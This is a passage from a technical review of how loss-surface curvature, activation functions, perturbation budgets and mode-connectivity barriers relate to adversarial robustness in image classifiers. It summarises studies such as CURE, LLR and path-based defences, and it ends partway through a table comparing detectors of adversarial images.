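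Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first measured how adversarial training changes curvature. They took a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and trained it on adversarial examples for 20 more epochs. The large eigenvalues of the input-space Hessian, measured at 100 test images, fell sharply. Accuracy under twenty-step PGD with a bound of 4/255 rose from 0.2% to 56.9%.

The gap between weak and strong attacks also narrowed after retraining. The original network had 38.0% accuracy under a single FGSM step and 0.2% under PGD. The retrained network had 61.0% under FGSM, about four points above its accuracy under PGD. When the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient points roughly towards the worst allowed change to the input, so further steps add little.

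Lower curvature might cause the robustness or merely accompany it. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues dropped the adversarial examples and penalised curvature directly, a method they call CURE (curvature regularisation). Their starting point was the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z with standard normal entries. The full Hessian is too expensive to compute, but two gradients give an estimate of its effect in one direction:

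Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h.

Averaging over many directions would still be slow. Because the gradient tends to line up with the direction of greatest curvature, CURE uses only one direction, the signs of the gradient scaled to length 1. The penalty is then

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²,

and training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of this term. The penalty needs two backward passes through the network, compared with about ten for a strong attack.

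| Network | Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | – |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% | – |
| WideResNet-28×10 | ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% | – |
| WideResNet-28×10 | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% | – |

The AutoAttack figures come from Croce and Hein, who tested the CURE networks later. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already checked the larger network for gradient masking. Raising PGD to 100 steps lowered the network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and SPSA, a gradient-free attack, was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. AutoAttack then lowered accuracy by a further two to three points. Most of CURE's gain was therefore real, though smaller than the gain from adversarial training.

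### Penalising departures from a straight line: LLR

CURE compares gradients at two points. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead looked for the allowed change at which a linear prediction of the loss is most wrong. Their local-linearity measure is

γ(ε, x) = max over allowed δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|.

Adding and subtracting the linear prediction gives a bound that holds for every allowed change, with no assumption that the loss is quadratic:

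|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The loss can therefore rise sharply only if its gradient is steep or it departs from the linear prediction. Model B from the first section has the same gradient and curvature at its input as model A, but its loss reaches 2 near δ = −0.8, where the linear prediction is 0.14, so its γ is about 1.9, while model A's is zero.

Computing γ exactly is as hard as finding the worst attack, so Qin and colleagues estimate it with a gradient search. On model B, a search that starts at δ = 0 finds nothing, because the surface is linear there. A random start lands in the narrow region of high loss only one time in ten. An estimate of γ can therefore miss the same errors PGD misses.

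On real networks, however, the measure distinguished some clear failures. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks adversarially with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps of PGD and estimated γ with 50 steps. It was around 10 for the networks trained with one or two steps, which had 0% robust accuracy under a strong attack, and around 0.1 for the other three, which had about 46%. A later section covers this kind of collapse, called catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy hardly varied among the last three networks, so the comparison mainly separates working defences from broken ones.

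The regulariser, LLR, adds both parts of the bound to the training loss:

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ_LLR·∇L(x)|,

where δ_LLR is the change that the search for γ returns, and λ and μ are weights. Qin and colleagues tested their networks with a "multi-targeted" attack, which aims at each wrong class in turn, takes 200 steps and restarts 20 times. On a WideResNet-40-8 for CIFAR-10, LLR had 52.81% robust accuracy against changes of 8/255, and adversarial training had 49.79%. Under a weaker twenty-step attack the order was the reverse, with 56.44% for LLR and 57.94% for adversarial training. The straighter surface of the LLR network made the weak attack a better guide to the strong one.

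LLR's reported robust accuracy also held up under later testing. AutoAttack measured it at 52.84%, and this was the only reported accuracy that AutoAttack did not lower, partly because the original evaluation used far more computation than AutoAttack. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At 16/255, robust accuracy was little more than 6% for both methods.

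Qin and colleagues also retrained CURE on the same network with a different activation function and learning-rate schedule. Its accuracy reached 45.51% under their strongest attack, so some of CURE's original shortfall probably came from training details.

### What these penalties show about cause

CURE and LLR show that a network can become robust without training on the loss of attacked images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training works by lowering curvature. That conclusion needs more evidence, because a penalty can change several properties of a network at once. CURE's penalty, for instance, falls if the loss surface becomes straighter, but also if all the gradients shrink.

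In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) separated curvature from gradient size by dividing the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by a constant barely changes this normalised curvature. To lower it, they gave the network smooth activation functions with adjustable curvature and limited how far each layer can stretch its inputs. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, robust accuracy rose only from 37.55% to 39.72%. A penalty on gradient size raised it to 61.06%, close to the 64.70% from adversarial training.

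The second-order formula helps to explain the difference. Its curvature term, ½kr², exceeds its gradient term, gr, only when k/g exceeds 2/r. At r = 0.1 that threshold is 20, and below it the gradient term accounts for most of the estimated increase in loss. Curvature could matter more at larger budgets.

The gradient penalty does not isolate the effect of gradient size either, because it also lowers curvature. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that gradient penalties and adversarial training each cut normalised curvature by more than three orders of magnitude, with curvature slightly higher in the adversarially trained model. Lower curvature may therefore explain some of the gradient penalty's success, even though Srinivas and colleagues found that low curvature by itself achieved little.

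LLR runs into a similar difficulty. Dropping its gradient term lowered robust accuracy only from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-28-8, though it cost almost six points on ImageNet. This might suggest that straightness does most of the work on CIFAR-10. But Qin and colleagues also show that, for cross-entropy, a small γ forces the gradient term to be small. If p is the probability of the correct label, then approximately

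|δ·∇L(x)| ≤ √(2γ/p).

Cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, so an allowed change that changes the logits a lot usually makes the loss curve too. With γ = 0.1 and p close to 1, the gradient can add at most about 0.45 to the loss. Penalising γ therefore also limits the slope, as long as the approximation holds.

A regulariser can also lower the measure it penalises without making the model more robust, for example by shrinking the logits. In the two-class model from the previous section, suppose the allowed changes to the image can move the margin by up to 3 in either direction from its starting value of 2. These changes can flip the label at every logit scale s, yet γ falls from about 10 at s = 10 to about 0.8 at s = 1 and about 0.07 at s = 0.25. Training limits this shrinkage because the loss on the unaltered image is already 0.47 at s = 0.25, but a penalty on γ still favours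 smaller logits.

Another cause is a weak search for the worst departure from linearity. Qin and colleagues trained two networks without the gradient term, one with a single search step for γ and the other with two. Both loss surfaces looked smooth when plotted around a test image. The two-step network had 44.50% robust accuracy under the strongest attack, but the one-step network had only 1.60%, despite classifying 93.03% of unaltered images correctly. The one-step search had probably missed large departures from linearity in directions that the plots did not show. That network's loss surface might also have been linear but too steep.

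For these reasons, flatter geometry is not enough to show that a new regulariser works. In *The Curvature Rate λ*, Poschl (2025) proposes one based on how fast a network's higher derivatives grow. Poschl reports that, on a toy dataset and MNIST, it gave similar accuracy to an established method, with flatter input-space geometry and better-calibrated confidence. None of these results measures robustness, so the method would still need testing under strong attacks.

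### Changing the activation function

A network's design can also affect curvature. Each unit applies an activation function σ to its input, and the second derivative σ″ contributes directly to the curvature of the network's output. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks that differed only in σ. As they had predicted, the largest eigenvalue of the input-space Hessian at the test images was higher for activations with a larger maximum σ″.

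The effect on robustness was less clear. With LiSHT, the most curved activation Singla and colleagues tested, the network reached 92.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but only 47.21% on its test images. With SiLU, the least curved, the figures were 56.15% and 48.91%. Lower curvature shrank the gap from 45 points to 7, almost entirely by lowering accuracy on the training images. When they stopped each run at its best point, LiSHT's test accuracy was slightly higher than SiLU's (50.31% against 49.41%), and the ordinary ReLU's was higher than both (51.06%). Low curvature reduced overfitting in long training runs, but early stopping did so at least as well on this dataset.

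Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) covered a much wider range in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They used three activation functions σ with an adjustable constant α, including x/(1 + e^(−αx)), for which the maximum of |σ″| is α/2. For each function, they adversarially trained a ResNet-18 at every integer α from 1 to 50 and tested it with AutoAttack.

Robust accuracy rose as the maximum of |σ″| increased to about 4, stayed highest between 4 and 10, and then fell. The three formulas gave nearly the same curve up to a maximum of about 15, even though their results differed at the same α. The peak was in the same range for a larger network, for CIFAR-100 and for two other adversarial training methods. At a maximum of 7, the best activation reached 54.79% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.37% for ReLU. Yu and colleagues trained only one network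 per setting, so small differences between neighbouring values could be noise, but the repeated pattern is unlikely to be.

This does not contradict Singla and colleagues, whose most curved activation has a maximum σ″ of only 2. But the maximum of |σ″| cannot explain robustness across all activations. ELU has a larger maximum than GELU (1.0 versus 0.8), yet its robust accuracy was lower (43.11% versus 51.69%). ReLU, whose sharp corner Yu and colleagues count as infinite curvature, still beat ELU, Swish and Mish.

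The experiment also does not isolate the curvature of the finished network, although its results are good evidence that activation functions influence robust training. All three formulas have the form f(αx)/α for a fixed function f, so a network can cancel a change in α by rescaling its weights and biases. In principle, networks with different values of α can compute the same functions, with the same input-space curvature. The value of α therefore probably affects which function training reaches, for example through the starting weights.

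Yu and colleagues attribute the peak to a flatter weight-space landscape. They found that the Hessian's diagonal entries, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, were smallest in magnitude when the maximum of |σ″| was between 4 and 10. This gives their explanation some support, but the networks they measured were not adversarially trained. The derivation that links σ″ to these entries also assumes squared error and a fully connected network with a single output.

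They also did not measure input-space curvature. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) cites a theorem that curvature in the weights bounds curvature in the input, so the two may be related. Measuring both in the adversarially trained networks would be a more direct test.

### How the budget changes the robust loss

A larger perturbation budget ε changes the weight-space landscape of the robust loss and makes the loss harder to minimise. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) studied why in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. The main reason is that the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so a tiny change in the weights can make a different perturbation the worst one and cause the training gradient to jump.

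Liu and colleagues give an example with a single weight θ, an input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + e^(θx)), which falls as θ becomes more negative. An attacker who can change x by up to ε will choose x = 1 + ε when θ is positive and x = 1 − ε when θ is negative. The robust loss therefore has a corner at θ = 0, where its slope jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2. With ε = 0.6, the slope is 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, so training can still lower the loss by making θ negative. With ε = 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so the minimum is at θ = 0, where the model gives the same output for every input. They prove that the same happens to every linear classifier once ε is large enough.

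For networks in general, they bound how much the gradient of the robust loss ρ can differ between two weight settings:

‖∇ρ(θ₁) − ∇ρ(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB.

Here A limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights and B limits how fast it changes with the input. As the two settings approach each other, the first term vanishes, leaving the second, which grows in proportion to ε.

Experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fitted this account. With larger perturbation budgets, up to 8/255, gradients were smaller early in training and the weights moved more slowly away from their starting values. Near the end, the gradients were larger and the weights kept fluctuating. Liu and colleagues then shifted the trained weights in opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found. The perturbations stayed similar when the weights were shifted along a random direction, but changed substantially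 along the direction of greatest curvature.

The largest eigenvalues of the weight-space Hessian also increased with the budget, even after adjusting for the overall size of the loss. Training for robustness against larger perturbations therefore led to sharper minima. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that flatter minima mean a more robust model, though the comparison is across different loss surfaces because each budget defines its own.

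Liu and colleagues tried to make optimisation easier by starting with a perturbation budget of zero and raising it gradually. This raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from about 42.7% to 44.3% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. For a VGG network, the change under Auto-PGD on the logit ratio was within the variation between runs. Difficult optimisation seems to reduce robustness somewhat, but raising the budget gradually recovered only a little of the loss.

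### Following an attack step by step

The two robust models in Durgule's study of PGD paths on Fashion-MNIST, which the first section introduced, also differ in their training budget. Both were trained on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked images, and a third copy of the network was trained on ordinary images alone. For each model, Durgule recorded a twenty-step PGD attack on 3,000 test images that the model classified correctly, with one random start per image. The published paths use an attack budget of 0.1. Separate tests of robust accuracy used all 10,000 test images and three random starts.

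| Training | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The average loss of the ordinary model rose quickly during the attack. The loss curves of the two adversarially trained models were similar and much lower, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. As noted in the first section, Durgule compares these losses with robust accuracies at 0.2. At 0.1 the accuracies are almost equal, so one would expect similar curves.

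The curves would probably separate at a budget of 0.2. When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. The model trained at 0.1 fails on about 90% of its initially correct images at a budget of 0.2, which alone implies an average final loss of about 0.63 or more. The model trained at 0.2 fails on only about 19%. Durgule also recorded paths at 0.2, so this would be easy to check. The published curves do show that loss at one budget is a poor guide to robustness at a larger one.

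The first-step gradient alignment was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the model trained at 0.2. These figures do not have this problem, because they were measured at the same budget as the models' nearly equal accuracies. Steady gradients are therefore not necessary for robustness to changes of 0.1.

Low alignment is still a reason to test the second model further. If the gradient keeps changing direction, PGD may be searching badly, and the 68.24% could be too high. AutoAttack, which Durgule suggests as future work, would help distinguish a robust model with an uneven loss surface from a less robust model that PGD failed to break.

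Durgule's third measure is the number of attack steps before the label changes. The ordinary model usually failed after the first step. The failures of the model trained at 0.1 were spread over many steps, and with the model trained at 0.2, a large group of images kept their label through the whole attack. Durgule considers this the clearest of the three measures.

It separates the ordinary model from the other two, but its advantage in comparing the robust models is less certain. The accuracies in the table suggest that about 85% of initially correct images should survive at 0.1 for one robust model and about 89% for the other, so most images never fail. The share of survivors is also the same as the robust accuracy under a single run of the attack, counted over images that were correct at the start. Only the timing of the failures adds information, and it depends on the step size as well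 as on the model.

Durgule kept the network small to make the paths easier to interpret. It has about 50,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. Comparing two such models cannot show how often a path measure would rank models correctly.

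## Barriers and connected paths between models and between inputs

The measures covered so far describe the loss around one image or one trained model. A barrier is the rise in loss along a path between the weights of two models. Researchers have looked for barriers in robust loss to learn how robust and ordinary models differ. They have also applied the idea to paths between two images, with the model held fixed.

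### Building a path and measuring its barrier

Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of two networks with the same architecture, and let φ(t) be a path from w₁ at t = 0 to w₂ at t = 1. The barrier, as defined in the first section, is the highest loss on the path minus the average loss of the two ends. If the ends have losses of 0.30 and 0.34 and the loss peaks at 1.10 at the midpoint, the barrier is 1.10 − 0.32 = 0.78.

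The straight line between two separately trained networks usually crosses a region of high loss, so researchers bend the path around it. A common choice is a quadratic Bezier curve, which has one adjustable control point θ, itself a full set of weights:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂.

The network at the midpoint has weights ¼w₁ + ½θ + ¼w₂. If θ is the average of w₁ and w₂, the curve is the straight line between them.

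Training the path means adjusting θ while w₁ and w₂ stay fixed. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw t at random between 0 and 1 and compute the weights φ(t).
2. Run that network on a batch of images and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights.
3. Multiply the gradient by 2t(1 − t), which is how strongly φ(t) depends on θ, and move θ against it.

This lowers the average loss along the path, so a short stretch of high loss can remain. Suppose training reduces the highest loss on the path in the case above from 1.10 to 0.35. The barrier then falls from 0.78 to 0.03, although neither model has changed.

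The formula works best when the endpoints have similar losses, and *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) defines it only for that case. If the losses differ, the formula gives a positive barrier even when the loss never rises above the higher endpoint. For example, if an ordinary model has a robust loss of 6 and an adversarially trained one has a robust loss of 1.5, the formula gives a barrier of 2.25 for a path whose loss falls steadily from the first to the second. For such pairs, the rise above the higher endpoint is a better measure.

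### Robust loss along ordinary paths

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, measured ordinary and robust loss along the same paths between VGG convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Each path connected two ordinary models, two adversarially trained models, or one of each. They trained each Bezier path on the full set of unaltered training images, then took nine networks from it, at t = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, and attacked each network with ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

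All three paths had a barrier in robust loss but none in ordinary loss. The barrier was more pronounced when at least one end was adversarially trained. Between two robust models, every network Zhao and colleagues tested on the path was less robust than the ends, even though its loss on unaltered images was similar. They interpret the barrier between ordinary and robust models as geometric evidence that robustness involves a trade-off.

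A simpler explanation is that the path was trained only for low loss on unaltered images, so any property that this loss does not measure could disappear. Another experiment in the paper, in which path training removed an unwanted behaviour instead of robustness, fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues connected two networks with planted backdoors, which assign a chosen label to any image that contains a small trigger pattern. The backdoors worked on at least 98% of triggered images at both ends. After the researchers trained a path on 2,500 clean images, the network at t = 0.1 had 88% accuracy on clean images, and the backdoor worked only 1.1% of the time.

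Zhao and colleagues also computed the largest eigenvalue of the input-space Hessian for networks along each path. It correlated strongly with the robust loss, and the same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100. However, they note that the eigenvalue did not necessarily correlate with the error rate under attack (one minus robust accuracy). As with scaled logits, differences in confidence along the path could change both the eigenvalue and the robust loss, which would produce part of the correlation.

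They explain the correlation with a proposition that has three assumptions:

- the ordinary loss is constant along the path;
- near each image, the loss is a quadratic function of the input;
- the input gradient points almost exactly along the direction of greatest curvature.

Under these assumptions, the robust loss changes from one network to the next by about ½ε² times the change in the largest eigenvalue. This is the second-order estimate with the starting loss and the gradient term held fixed.

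The proof has a gap where it treats the gradient's length as constant along the path. Zhao and colleagues derive this by differentiating the first assumption with respect to the image, which is valid only if the loss at every input near the image is constant along the path. Those inputs include the attacked images, so the robust loss would also be constant and there could be no barrier. The proof needs a separate assumption that the gradient stays the same length while the curvature changes.

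The alignment assumption also fits adversarially trained networks better than ordinary ones. If c is the alignment between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature, the main term in the proof is (2c − 1)λ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an alignment of 0.90 after adversarial training and 0.43 for an ordinary network, which gives 0.80λ and −0.14λ respectively. The proposition therefore plausibly explains paths between robust models, but it is a weak explanation for paths that start at ordinary models.

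In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues trained the paths adversarially. At each step they sampled t, attacked the network φ(t) with PGD, and updated θ on the attacked images. The barrier disappeared between two robust models and between two ordinary ones. It remained between an ordinary model and a robust one, but those endpoints have very different robust losses, which makes a barrier unavoidable under the usual formula. The same two robust models can therefore have a clear barrier on one path and none on another.

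They also tested whether combining models from a path defends against attacks. They averaged the outputs of randomly chosen networks from an ordinary path and attacked the average with adversarial examples made for one of the end models. The attack success rate fell only from 85% to 79%, even though the attacker knew nothing about the path. Most of the adversarial examples that fooled the end model therefore also fooled other models on the path.

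### How the order of neurons creates barriers

The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Reordering them, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, gives a different point in weight space but the same function. A two-neuron network shows what this does to a path:

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x),

where relu(z) is the larger of z and zero. This network outputs x for every input. Its input weights are (1, −1) and its output weights are also (1, −1). Swapping the neurons changes both pairs to (−1, 1) and leaves the function as it was. But halfway between the two settings all four weights are zero, so the midpoint network outputs zero for every input.

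The network at position t on the same line outputs (1 − 2t)²x. Suppose it classifies by the sign of its output, its loss is logistic, and the input x = 3 has a positive correct label. The loss is about 0.05 at both ends and 0.69 at the midpoint, so there is a barrier of 0.64 between a network and a reordered copy of itself, even though the two have the same adversarial examples. Because (1 − 2t)² is positive everywhere except at the midpoint, every other network on the line makes the same decisions as the ends.

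A real layer with 64 neurons can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways, and nothing in training makes two separately trained networks arrive at the same order. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, therefore reorder one network's neurons before connecting it to the other. They run both networks on the same images. For each layer, they measure how strongly each neuron in one network correlates with each neuron in the other, then find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. This takes little compute, and the reordered network computes the same function as before.

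Alignment raised the lowest accuracy along paths between ordinary models. For a small ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, this minimum rose from 82.8% to 87.8%, while the models at the ends of the path averaged 89.0%. For GoogLeNet, a much larger network, it rose only from 92.1% to 93.1%.

Tatro and colleagues then connected pairs of adversarially trained CIFAR-100 models, training each path on attacked images. Without neuron alignment, the paths had barriers in both ordinary and robust accuracy. Alignment removed or greatly reduced the barrier in ordinary accuracy and substantially reduced the one in robust accuracy. The researchers conclude that the barrier between robust models is mostly an artefact of neuron order. On the aligned path for a 32-layer residual network, the midpoint was more accurate than the endpoints, by 5.3% on unaltered images and 1.3% under PGD. The gain under PGD is small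 enough that a stronger attack could erase it.

These results do not fully explain the barriers in Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, which used paths trained on unaltered images, whereas Tatro and colleagues trained theirs on attacked ones. Zhao and colleagues also removed the barrier between robust VGG models by training the path adversarially, without reordering any neurons. Network size may explain the difference, since two of the three networks that Tatro and colleagues used have fewer than half a million weights, and alignment matters most for small networks. The images used to train the path and the order of the neurons clearly both affect the barrier, even though neither changes what the end models compute.

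### Training paths for several attacks

Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, used paths to find more robust models. A network trained against one kind of perturbation is often weak against another, so they connected two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 and the other against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1. An ordinary path between them had low robust accuracy against both attacks, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding.

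They then trained the path on attacked images. At each step of the attack, they tried an ℓ∞ move and an ℓ2 move and kept whichever raised the loss more. The best network on the resulting path had 48.19% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD and 48.63% under ℓ2 PGD, compared with 49.03% and 29.66% for the ℓ∞-trained baseline. A single network trained against both attacks in the same way, without a path, had 48.57% and 45.92%.

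The path therefore raised the lower of the two accuracies by 2.27 points over that single network. Some of this gain may come from extra computation, since the path took 350 epochs in total (150 for each end and 50 for the path itself) and the single network took 200. Wang and colleagues tested with PGD and with the combined attack they used in training, which lowered the best network's accuracy to 46.52%. They did not report AutoAttack results. Under one of their stricter measures, an image had to survive each attack separately, including ℓ1 changes that this path had not been trained against, and only 36.3% of images did.

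Here the path serves as a way of generating candidate models. The evidence that a candidate is robust still comes from attacking it.

### Other ways to measure the space between models

Four works from 2025 and 2026 refine earlier findings about the loss landscape between or around trained models. None of their main experiments includes an adversarial attack, so their relevance to robustness is indirect.

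A path can have low loss everywhere and still be so narrow that a small step sideways raises the loss. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (Calatrava, Zhang and Wang, 2026) therefore trains the path so that nearby weights also have low loss. At each sampled point, the method first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, then uses the gradient there to update the path. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, this cut the sharpness at the path's midpoint, measured as the largest rise in loss within a small radius, from 0.69 to 0.36. Accuracy on unaltered images rose only from 92.07% to 92.33%, but under the strongest defocus blur it rose from 46.35% to 52.44%.

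Calatrava and colleagues report negative barriers on blurred images, down to −1.36 for the ResNet-18 under Gaussian blur. Their barriers can be negative because they use the loss at the midpoint of the path instead of the maximum along it, which also means their values are not directly comparable with those in other papers. They attribute the negative values to the models at the ends of the path, which had no sharpness-aware training and deteriorated faster under blur. A strongly negative barrier can therefore reflect poor endpoint models as much as a good midpoint. They also caution that flatness in weight space does not necessarily imply robustness to changes in the input, and they leave tests with FGSM and PGD attacks to future work.

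Kiss and colleagues found narrow peaks in accuracy close to the ends of paths. They aligned pairs of very wide ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and moved each one a tenth of the way along the straight line to its partner. Test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving the same distance towards a random point or a partner with unmatched neurons gave no such gain. In networks with 95% of the weights removed, the gain was about 1.5 points. The barrier formula misses these peaks because it uses only the highest loss on the path. As these peaks illustrate, the loss can change quickly over a short distance, so a test of nine evenly spaced networks could miss a narrow rise.

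Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, use curvature and noise to explain why training stays near one solution even when low-loss paths lead to others. Their simplest model is a valley with a level floor and walls that become steeper along its length. The loss is ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the valley and x is the distance from its centre. Random noise keeps pushing the weights up the walls, and steeper walls give a higher loss. Averaged over time, this has the same effect as a slope along the floor with height T·ln g(y), where T is the strength of the noise. If the curvature g rises from 10 to 100, the noise creates an effective barrier of about 2.3T, which they call an entropic barrier, even though the floor is level.

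Di Carlo and colleagues found the same pattern in residual networks on CIFAR-10. The loss stayed low along the paths between models, but the curvature in weight space rose sharply towards the middle. When they placed a network partway along a path and resumed training, returning it to the path every 15 steps, it drifted back to the nearest end, even where the loss there was slightly higher. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, both of which add noise. They acknowledge that their methods may favour certain kinds of paths, so other paths between the same models could have less curvature.

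An entropic barrier affects where training ends up, but an attacker never has to cross it because the attack changes only the input to a finished model. The barrier might help explain why adversarial training settles on one robust solution and not another, but checking this would require the same measurements on adversarially trained models.

Topological measures avoid choosing a path by examining a whole region. *Landscaper*, a software package by Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026), computes the loss on a grid around one model, usually in the two to five directions of greatest curvature. It then raises an imaginary water level. Each local minimum starts a separate pool, and two pools merge when the water reaches the lowest pass between them. The height from a minimum to its pass is its persistence. The package combines these heights into a single number, the saddle–minimum average distance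 (SMAD):

SMAD = average over minima of (persistence / range of the loss) × (points in the basin / all points).

For example, suppose a grid of 100 points has losses from 0 to 2 and two basins, one with persistence 1.0 and 60 points and the other with persistence 0.5 and 40 points. The terms are then 0.30 and 0.10, and SMAD is 0.20. Lower SMAD values indicate a smoother region.

Chen and colleagues report that adding skip connections to a ResNet-20, which is known to smooth the loss, lowered SMAD by a factor of about forty, from 5.7 × 10⁻³ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The standard deviation of the first figure was 9.8 × 10⁻³, larger than the figure itself, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In another test, a well-trained CIFAR-10 network had a SMAD of 0.13, compared with 0.23 for an undertrained one and 0.29 for one that had memorised a small training set. An advantage of SMAD over a barrier for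 evaluating models is that it doesn't require a second model. It still depends on the chosen directions and the size of the grid, and it uses only directions in weight space.

### Paths between images

In input space, the model stays fixed and the path runs from one image to another. Before researchers measured barriers along such paths, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) asked in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* whether the inputs that a network assigns to one class form a single connected region or many separate ones.

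Their search starts with the straight line between two images that have the same predicted label. If the line leaves the class, they move its midpoint by the smallest change that restores the label, then repeat the procedure on each half. They tested CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, on 1,000 pairs in each of three settings. The first image in each pair was natural. Depending on the setting, the second was another natural image, an adversarial example made from a different class, or random noise altered to receive the same label. They found a nearly straight path in every case.

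The regions are connected but not convex. A random mixture of two natural images from a region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually did not. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that straight paths between natural images usually stay inside a region because they mostly avoid the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive. In a smaller CIFAR-10 network, they identified 200 directions in which the decision boundary curves most and to which the network is most sensitive. They measured how much of a change lies in those directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.64 for adversarial perturbations, 0.25 for random noise and 0.10 for the difference between two natural images.

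An adversarial example can therefore belong to the same connected region as natural images of the class it imitates, so the existence of a path does not distinguish the two. A path is also not a sign of robustness. The search for one relies on small changes that give a midpoint the desired label, as a targeted attack does, so paths should be easier to find in a network that is easy to fool.

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, took two images that GoogLeNet assigns to the same ImageNet class and computed the loss for that class along the straight line between them. Where the loss peaked, they adjusted the image to lower it, allowing only changes at right angles to the line. For two natural images, a single adjustment brought the loss below 0.001 along the whole path through the adjusted image. The change was almost invisible,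 and they note that the procedure resembles the search for an adversarial example.

A path from a natural image to an adversarial one needed more work. In their example, they altered a photograph of a revolver until the network classified it as a golf ball, then connected it to a real golf ball. One adjustment left further barriers on both halves of the path, and they had to repeat the procedure on each. They then measured the barriers on the original straight lines for 5,000 pairs of each kind:

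| Loss on the straight line | Two natural images | Natural and adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, mean | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| Peak, median | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Rise above the higher end, mean | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| Rise above the higher end, median | 0.47 | 5.30 |

The attack may not explain all of this large contrast, because the two groups also differ in what their images show. Both images in a natural pair show the same kind of object, while each adversarial image started as a photograph from another class. Halfway along the line from the golf ball to the altered revolver, the image is an equal blend of two different objects, and the adversarial pattern is at half strength. A natural photograph that the network mistakes for a golf ball might produce a similar barrier. Measuring the barriers for such pairs would show how much of the difference is due to the attack.

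Vrabel and colleagues also found connected inputs in an untrained network with random weights, where the loss stayed below 0.001 along a path of four straight segments. They conjecture that such connectivity is a general property of high-dimensional spaces. Their argument divides the space into small cubes and assumes that each cube's output is independent of its neighbours', an assumption they acknowledge is unrealistic. If the conjecture is right, connectivity alone is not evidence of what a network has learned, and only the height and shape of the barriers could be informative.

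### Detecting adversarial images from their barriers

The difference in barriers suggests a way to recognise attacked images. Vrabel and colleagues choose one low-loss reference image for each class. For a new image, they take the class that the network predicts, compute the loss along the line to that class's reference, and combine these losses with the network's sorted logits. A simple classifier then compares these numbers with stored examples and labels the image natural or adversarial.

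They tested the detector on a VGG-16 network against five attacks: FGSM, PGD, BIM (an iterated form of FGSM), and DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner (C&W), which look for very small changes that alter the label. For each attack, the table compares the detector's accuracy with that of the best of five earlier detectors.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: barrier detector | CIFAR-10: best earlier | CIFAR-100: barrier detector | CIFAR-100: best earlier |
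|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8% | 99.6% | 67.3% | 99.5% |
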